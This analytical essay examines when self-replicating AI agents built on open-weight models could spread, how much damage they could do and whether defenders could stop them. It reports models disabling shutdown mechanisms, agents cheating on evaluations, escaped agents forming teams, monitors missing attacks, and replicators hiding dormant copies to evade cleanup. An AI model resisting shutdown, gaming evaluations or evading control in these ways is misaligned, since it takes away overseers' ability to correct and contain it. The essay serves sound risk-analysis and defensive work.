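
The abilities of open-weight models improve in steps. The best model an attacker can download stays the same until a developer releases a better one, which then becomes available to everyone at once. If the old model gave a replicator an R of 0.7 and the new one gives it 1.7, there is no period in which replicators almost work. The two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models that Palisade tested, one version apart, fell on either side of such a step.

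The company behind a hosted model can respond to misuse by retraining the model, blocking certain requests, closing accounts or withdrawing the model, and each change takes effect for all users. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this to copies already downloaded because, as Nolan notes, no company controls where they run. It can take the file off its own page, but removing the capability would require everyone who downloaded the file to delete it. The developer can train the next model to be safer, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

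A released model can also become more dangerous later. Earlier researchers had judged models the size of the Toronto worm's too weak to pose a serious threat from hacking or self-replication. The Toronto researchers think these models could already reason well enough and mostly lacked information. For example, a small model might work out what was wrong with a server but be unable to write the attack without errors. Their harness supplied the missing knowledge at the right moment. If they are right, somebody could write better software around weights that seemed safe at release and turn them into a working replicator months later.

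Tests before release can therefore give false reassurance, particularly if the testers use a simple harness. They are still worth doing, because a developer can't prevent this use of its model after publishing it. After that, the only ways to lower R are to make machines harder to capture and copies easier to remove.

Once a capable replicator can be built from public weights, one person's decision is enough to release it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have the necessary skill and hardware, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing a replicator in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

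1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

In this example, a release is more likely than not even though 99.99% of the people behave responsibly each year. The real numbers are unknown, and the chance per person may be far lower, since criminals have cheaper tools and gain little from replication. But the number of capable people grows as models improve, because the model supplies more of the skill. Similarly, if several companies can train a model good enough for replication, only one has to publish its weights for such a model to become public, even if the others are cautious.

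### How fast models are improving

METR tracks AI progress with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

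A simple formula connects this trend to R. If a model is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* with a time horizon of *h* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Suppose that replication is a ten-hour task for a skilled person and that each copy gets four attempts:

| Time horizon | Chance that an attempt succeeds | R | Time since the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 6% | 0.25 | – |
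| 5 hours | 25% | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 10 hours | 50% | 2 | 7.2 months |
| 20 hours | 71% | 2.8 | 10.8 months |

A replicator would go from having almost no chance of spreading to doubling with each generation in about seven months. The ten hours are an assumption, but a different length would change only the dates, not the pace. By the same formula, Claude's rise from 6% to 81% in the Palisade study should have taken about 13 months. It took nine, but the comparison is rough because the number of runs was small.

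*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time of 3.6 months changed by less than 10% (about 11 days) in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so METR's data are better evidence of how quickly models will pass through the region around the threshold than of exactly when they will do so. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

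How hard it is for AI to handle tasks ten times longer also depends on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Replication probably takes a skilled person more than half an hour, so it most likely falls above that range, where rapid past gains on short tasks are no guide to future progress.

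The trend may not apply to every skill that a replicator needs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Models have done less well at work that requires judgement. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

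Most steps of replication are easy to check, since an agent can test whether it controls a machine and whether the new copy responds. Surviving afterwards depends more on judgement, such as knowing which networks to avoid or when to stay quiet, and the results of those choices may not appear for weeks. A replicator might therefore become very good at making copies but remain bad at keeping them running, which would hold R down because each copy would have fewer chances to replicate.

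Progress could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November, so there was no sign of the slowdown by then.

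METR's trend describes the best public models, most of which are hosted. Open-weight models lag behind, and GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after the first hosted model that could build complete software attacks. If that lag were typical, open-weight models would have time horizons about 2.6 times shorter than those of the best models. The lag would delay the crossing by months but wouldn't make it more gradual.

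### What Anthropic and Cotra expect

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's results in simplified tests by the end of the year if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". This is more limited than much of the coverage suggests. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), for example, shortened the first part to small models being able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The devices in the simplified tests required no login, so success there is a long way from spreading across real devices.

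In that test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in every trial but one, and seven in the remaining trial, according to 华尔街见闻. A small model that occasionally reached two or three would not have matched it.

In early December, it was unclear whether any small model had done so. Finding out would require running the same test on the small models released since October. One model of the right size, Qwen3.6-27B, had already done something arguably harder in Palisade's four-country chain, five months before the forecast. But the servers in that chain had data-centre GPUs and ran familiar software, while Zhou and Freeman's forecast was about unfamiliar, much weaker devices. It is best read as a claim about when small models will cope with cheap hardware, and GPU servers would be no safer if it proved wrong.

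Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, expects change on a similar timescale but is worried about much more than replication. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in August, Cotra (2026) expected "extremely rapid advances in capabilities" over the next six months, to February 2027. Cotra wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating of six months earlier, and doubted that another warning would necessarily come before it was too late.

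Cotra's wording makes clear that the distance to a takeover is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. The observations behind it are more useful here. Cotra, an experienced researcher who had read the early reports, expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but found 1,200 that had formed teams. Because Cotra so badly underestimated what the agents had done, outside experts might also misjudge how close replication is.

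By November, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. That month, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's study of Anthropic, that the company had already crossed the threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It may not compound, because AI could double the speed of research once without doubling it again. But even a single doubling would matter for replication. If time horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, R would rise from 0.25 to 2 in under four months.

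### Could the change still be gradual?

Some sudden jumps in AI ability result from how researchers score answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Larger GPT-3 models seemed to improve suddenly at arithmetic when an answer earned credit only if every digit was right. The same models improved smoothly when the score measured how far each answer was from the correct one. The mathematics is the same as in the replication example. If each digit is right with probability *s*, a five-digit answer is right with probability *s*^5, which stays low for a long time and then rises steeply as *s* increases.

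This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark on which models suddenly start replicating. But replication itself does have a threshold, because a copy that completes only seven of the eight steps produces no descendants, however researchers score it. The objection is more useful for forecasting, because a change with abrupt effects can still be predictable if the underlying abilities improve smoothly. For example, Claude Opus 4's results on the separate steps showed that it was closer to replicating than its overall score of 6% suggested.

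Such forecasts would only partly work. Researchers can use benchmarks to measure how well a model performs each step on a test machine, but R also depends on how many weak machines exist and how quickly their owners respond, which benchmarks don't measure.

#### Defenders

Defenders improve too, and because an attacker has to do well at all eight steps, they can lower R by making just one step harder. In the 90% row of the first table, lowering one step from 90% to just under 52% would push R below 1. Requiring a login on devices that currently accept commands from anybody could have that large an effect on a small model that is poor at breaking in.

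Defenders don't act together. Companies that are already careful will adopt new protections first, and a replicator can keep attacking the others. Owners have also been slow to install fixes. A fix for the flaw that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms exploited in 2017 had been available for months before either appeared. Such fixes can stop a conventional worm, but the Toronto researchers point out that an AI worm could look for another way in. They suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. That could help a great deal, but repairs would still have to reach machines one owner at a time, while a new open-weight model reaches attackers in a day.

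#### Running out of machines

No replicator can grow exponentially forever. If copies choose their targets at random, R falls in proportion to the share of suitable machines that are still vulnerable and don't already have a copy. A replicator that starts with an R of 1.72 stops growing when about 42% of suitable machines are no longer available, and one that starts at 2.65 stops at about 62%.

The Toronto experiment shows the effect on a small scale. Over a week, the worm spread from its first machine to 20.4 others on average, so each copy, including the first, produced about 0.95 new copies. The ratio has to be below 1 on a closed network, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent. It doesn't mean the worm would die out on a larger network.

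Whether this limit makes the change gradual depends on how many suitable machines there are. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies. With a three-day doubling time, a population starting from one copy would pass that number around day 51 if nothing slowed it earlier. The limit would cap the damage but have little effect in the first month. It would matter much sooner if the replicator could break into and use only a few hundred machines. Nobody knows how many GPU servers it could break into and use.

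#### Warning from early failures

Perhaps the best argument for a gradual change is that failed replicators might give defenders time to prepare. Attackers rarely get new malware right the first time, and CARBONATO already combines a spreading botnet with an AI agent. If many people release flawed replicators, investigators should find some of them.

How much warning to expect depends on the number of early attempts. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a lineage produces about three copies on average. With the 1% chance of discovery per copy used in section 3, one such lineage would have about a 3% chance of being discovered. If 50 such releases produced about 150 copies, the chance that somebody discovered at least one would be about 78%. Lineages also get larger as R approaches 1, averaging about ten copies at 83% success per step and 118 at 84%. But this range of success rates is very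 narrow, and a single model release could skip it.

People would also have to understand what they had found, and OpenAI's staff were slow to understand their agents' message boards. A growing lineage would leave less time for such delays. If its population doubled every three days, it would reach 100,000 copies in about 50 days, which is shorter than the gap between the start of the incident and its disclosure in three of the four 2026 cases in section 3. Doubling every seven days would leave more time, because the population would take nearly four months to reach 100,000 copies and would number only about a dozen on day 25.

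## How much harm could a replicator do, and could it be stopped?

The first replication in the wild might cost somebody only a few dollars in electricity. Serious harm would follow only if the copies kept multiplying, survived attempts to remove them, and did something destructive. Many replicators might never meet all three conditions. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that some systems might spread widely but still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

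### METR's rogue replication model

In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown with nobody in control of them. The path to harm has five steps: a model gets loose, earns or steals resources, grows into a large population, survives attempts to shut it down, and causes damage. Some of these steps now look easier than they did in 2024, while others remain untested.

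Escaping the developer's control is now the easiest step, at least for open-weight models. Anyone can download a model that can replicate on easy targets, so nobody has to steal one. No hosted model is known to have exfiltrated its weights.

Resources are harder to get because renting them is expensive. Air and colleagues' prices imply a cost of $24 to $48 a day for one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, so 10,000 copies would need $88 million to $175 million a year. To earn that much, they would have to run a large business, probably a criminal one, and move the money through companies that check identities. Stealing computing power avoids the need to earn or move this money. Ten thousand GPUs are less than 0.1% of the data-centre GPUs that the Toronto researchers estimate shipped in four years. The evidence from 2026 also points towards theft, since OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's container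 and the Toronto worm's design relies on captured GPUs. An income therefore looks less necessary than it did in 2024.

Views about whether AI systems can copy themselves have changed the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's model, reported that AI systems struggled to fix their own mistakes and couldn't robustly deploy working copies of themselves. It warned that they could overcome these barriers within a few model generations. By May 2026, they had done so on easy targets. Growth to thousands of copies is still untested. The largest experiment reached about 20 machines on a network full of planted weaknesses.

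There is some evidence that models may resist shutdown. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, the host describes experiments in which models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism even though researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. But nobody has tested whether a model could hide from investigators for months, which is much harder than disabling a switch.

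Causing damage requires abilities that replication tests don't measure, and it can conflict with replication. A copy that wiped its own machine's disk would destroy itself, so a destructive replicator would have to wait until it had spread, or attack machines it didn't need.

METR has since studied rogue deployments inside AI companies, a related threat that skips several of these steps because the weights and hardware are already in one place. In this 2026 work, METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent like this might start unauthorised copies to get more computing power for its task. It would not need to earn money or break into anything, but the company would still own the machines and could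 switch them off.

### What ordinary worms have done

Ordinary worms provide the best evidence of how much damage self-spreading software can do.

| Worm | Reach | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | Millions of Windows computers | Companies and researchers blocked the web addresses it used to get orders, but many machines stayed infected for years |
| Mirai (2016) | Hundreds of thousands of home devices | Restarting a device removed it, but the device could soon catch it again |
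| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 computers in 7 hours | A researcher activated its kill switch |
| NotPetya (2017) | About 660,000 computers | It spread within networks but not between them |

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines the two worms of 2017. Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry checked whether a nonsense web address was live, and stopped if it was. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which largely ended the damage. Some network operators may have blocked the address, unwittingly putting their own machines at greater risk. The number of infected computers had been doubling about every 1.2 hours, so another eight hours at that pace would have brought it to about 24 million.

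Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a similar worm today, partly because defenders would start unplugging machines and security has improved since 2017.

Their figures can also be used to estimate how many computers an AI replicator would have to hit to cause a catastrophe. Lloyd's, the insurance market, modelled severe worm attacks that cost about $2,600 per infected computer, while NotPetya cost about $17,000 per computer. At those rates, a replicator that destroyed the data on 100,000 computers would do between $260 million and $1.7 billion of damage. It would have to hit roughly 6 million to 38 million computers to do $100 billion.

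Few computers can run a capable model, so AI copies probably couldn't reach that many machines by installing themselves on each one. But they could write an ordinary worm and release it. The hardest part, according to Halstead and Righetti, is developing what they call an elite exploit, an attack on widely used software that takes control of a machine without the victim doing anything. They estimate that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one, expected damage from such worms would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A person could cause all of that harm by asking a model for help, without any AI system replicating. Replication would mainly make such attacks harder to end, since the police couldn't stop them by arresting somebody.

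The older worms are a better guide to how long a replicator might last. The coalition against Conficker largely cut its operators off from the infected machines, but cleaning those machines was left to their owners, and many never did it. Cutting off an operator's orders would do even less against an AI replicator that made its own decisions. Mirai got into cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords that owners never changed. Its creators published the code, and other people were still releasing variants after the police caught the creators.

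### What AI would change

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* argues that patching a fixed set of flaws has always been enough to interrupt a worm, but wouldn't stop one that works out a new attack for each machine. The claim about the past is a little too strong, because NotPetya also infected patched computers. It stole passwords from the memory of machines it had already captured and used them to log in to others on the same network.

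NotPetya had only the methods built into it. If an AI worm found that a machine was patched, it could look for a weak password, a careless setting or a flaw published that week, so defenders would have no single fix that works everywhere. An AI worm might not need a sophisticated exploit, because it could use different ordinary weaknesses on different machines. Halstead and Righetti excluded worms that can change their own code after release from their study, so their damage estimates may not apply to an AI worm.

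AI would also make a worm much slower, at least at first. A replicator that doubled every three days would be 60 times slower than WannaCry and would take about seven weeks to reach 100,000 copies. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software get installed within two weeks to three months. Much of that patching could happen while a slow replicator was still spreading, whereas WannaCry was largely over before anyone could organise patching on that scale.

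A worm that uses AI still can't reach a machine that is off the network. The NotPetya worm almost wiped out all of the shipping company Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived.

### Switching off a hosted model

If a rogue agent's weights are still on its developer's hardware, someone can stop it by turning that hardware off. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a person could have unplugged the right machines as a last resort.

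The difficulty is noticing dangerous behaviour in time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitors still miss many attacks. In ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

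None of this would work on a replicator that carried its own weights. Defenders would have to find and disable every copy, or at least keep the copies from multiplying.

### Isolating networks

Separating networks can stop an outbreak before anyone has cleaned a single machine. Suppose that in each generation an infected GPU server leads to 0.5 more servers and 2 household devices, and an infected device leads to 0.5 more devices and 0.18 servers. Neither kind of machine could sustain the outbreak alone. Together, they make the infected population grow each generation by a factor of:

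0.5 + √(2 × 0.18) = 1.1

If defenders blocked all traffic between the servers and the devices, the factor would drop to 0.5 and the outbreak would shrink. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example in which isolation, together with controls on what agents can store, cuts the factor from 1.092 to 0.381. The example's numbers are also invented, and it concerns malicious instructions passing between agents rather than copied weights, but the mathematics is the same.

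Isolation should work especially well against a worm like the Toronto one. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* that with this design "a camera becomes a thinking node in the attack network". But the camera relies on captured GPUs to plan attacks, so it can't plan any more once it is cut off from all of them.

The drawback of isolation is the disruption it causes. A company can disconnect one office for a day, but a country can't easily do without the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a graded response to an AI system that actively resists control. It starts with monitoring and targeted isolation, then moves to shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and ends with shutting down electricity and other critical infrastructure. Cutting off electricity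 could kill people on life support. *The Closing Window* cites a report by the research organisation RAND that considers more extreme options, such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground.

These measures would do far more harm than a small replicator. They would make sense only against an AI system that threatened something worse, and such a system might already have prepared for them. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should make food, medicine and power supplies more resilient now, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect it to be survivable.

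### Cleaning machines

Cleaning has to be nearly complete, or the outbreak restarts. If defenders removed 99% of 100,000 copies but didn't repair the weaknesses, the remaining 1,000 could grow back to 100,000 in about 20 days at a three-day doubling time. The missed copies might also be the best hidden ones. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system could leave dormant copies on many devices and become active again once the emergency measures ended. Owners could also reinstall the replicator by restoring infected backups.

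*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a self-sustaining population of agents is loose across many organisations, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. A government can order companies within its borders to shut down copies, but copies in other countries would be out of its reach. Many owners of home devices wouldn't know that their devices were running a copy.

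### Withdrawing weights and computing power

Taking a replicator's weights off model-sharing sites would stop new downloads there, but copies of the replicator could still pass the weights on directly. *The Closing Window* adds that even if the authorities recovered a leaked model, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

Cloud companies could close the accounts of copies that rent hardware. This is probably the easiest way to limit a replicator's growth, since large-scale renting leaves payment records and few companies have thousands of GPUs to rent. But it wouldn't stop copies running on stolen hardware, and a replicator that grew slowly could spread its rentals over many small providers.

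Governments could go further and require chips that run only with a valid licence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed this in 2024, according to Axios. It acknowledged that the existing technology needs hardening against determined attackers, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Millions of GPUs already in use would presumably remain outside the system. A hijacked GPU would also have a valid licence, because its real owner would have paid for one. The authorities could revoke the licence only after learning that the machine was infected, so licensing would speed up the response to known infections but wouldn't help detect them.

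### Finding the flaws first

AI can find weaknesses for defenders as well as attackers, and it can write the repairs. Halstead and Righetti think the risk from worms would rise in the first two weeks to three months after the release of a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws, because AI speeds up the development of attacks much more than the installation of patches. They think developers could start to benefit after about 6 to 12 months, as they replaced old software with new versions that AI had checked before release. The long-term effect is unclear, partly because AI might keep finding flaws in software that people already use.

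Even a fast response leaves some machines exposed. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched unusually quickly, fixing 80% of the servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23 days. A replicator could still look for the rest, and it might find other weaknesses in the patched servers.

Giving defenders early access to a new model would help in the first few months after its public release. Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey experts and forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents per round. The median respondent in both groups thought a four-month head start would reduce the risk from worms, though several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Early access also does little to protect old routers whose manufacturers no longer issue updates.

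### Could anyone shut it down?

Ladish warned in May 2026 that a rogue AI might soon be impossible to shut down, Futurism reported. The underlying argument, which Air, Ladish and colleagues make in their paper, is that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, so people would have to disable every copy.

He is probably right that nobody could be sure of removing every copy, since hidden copies, foreign machines and saved weights would make that very difficult. Conficker, a worm that had no way to devise new means of survival, lasted for years despite a large coalition working against it.

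But people don't have to remove every copy to keep the harm small. The remaining Conficker infections became a nuisance that most computer users never noticed. Sourbut notes that cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year and that the damage is largely manageable, mostly because defenders keep finding and repairing weaknesses. A slow replicator with a weak model might only add to that damage. It would also compete with AI companies and security firms that have better models and far more hardware. The experts who spoke to Live Science doubted that large models could spread unnoticed through monitored networks. If they are right, the strongest replicators would stay rare.

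This reply is convincing if the replicator stays slow and weak. It might not, because a surviving population could download a better open-weight model when one came out and install it on the machines it already held. Defenders would also have better models by then, but they would still depend on millions of owners to install patches. A population that had been a nuisance for a year could then become dangerous without having to spread again.

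The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether defenders can shrink the population faster than its models improve, which nobody knows. Defenders would have the best chance early on, while there were few copies and the model was weak. Removing 99% of the copies would leave 1,000 from a population of 100,000 but only about one from a population of 100.
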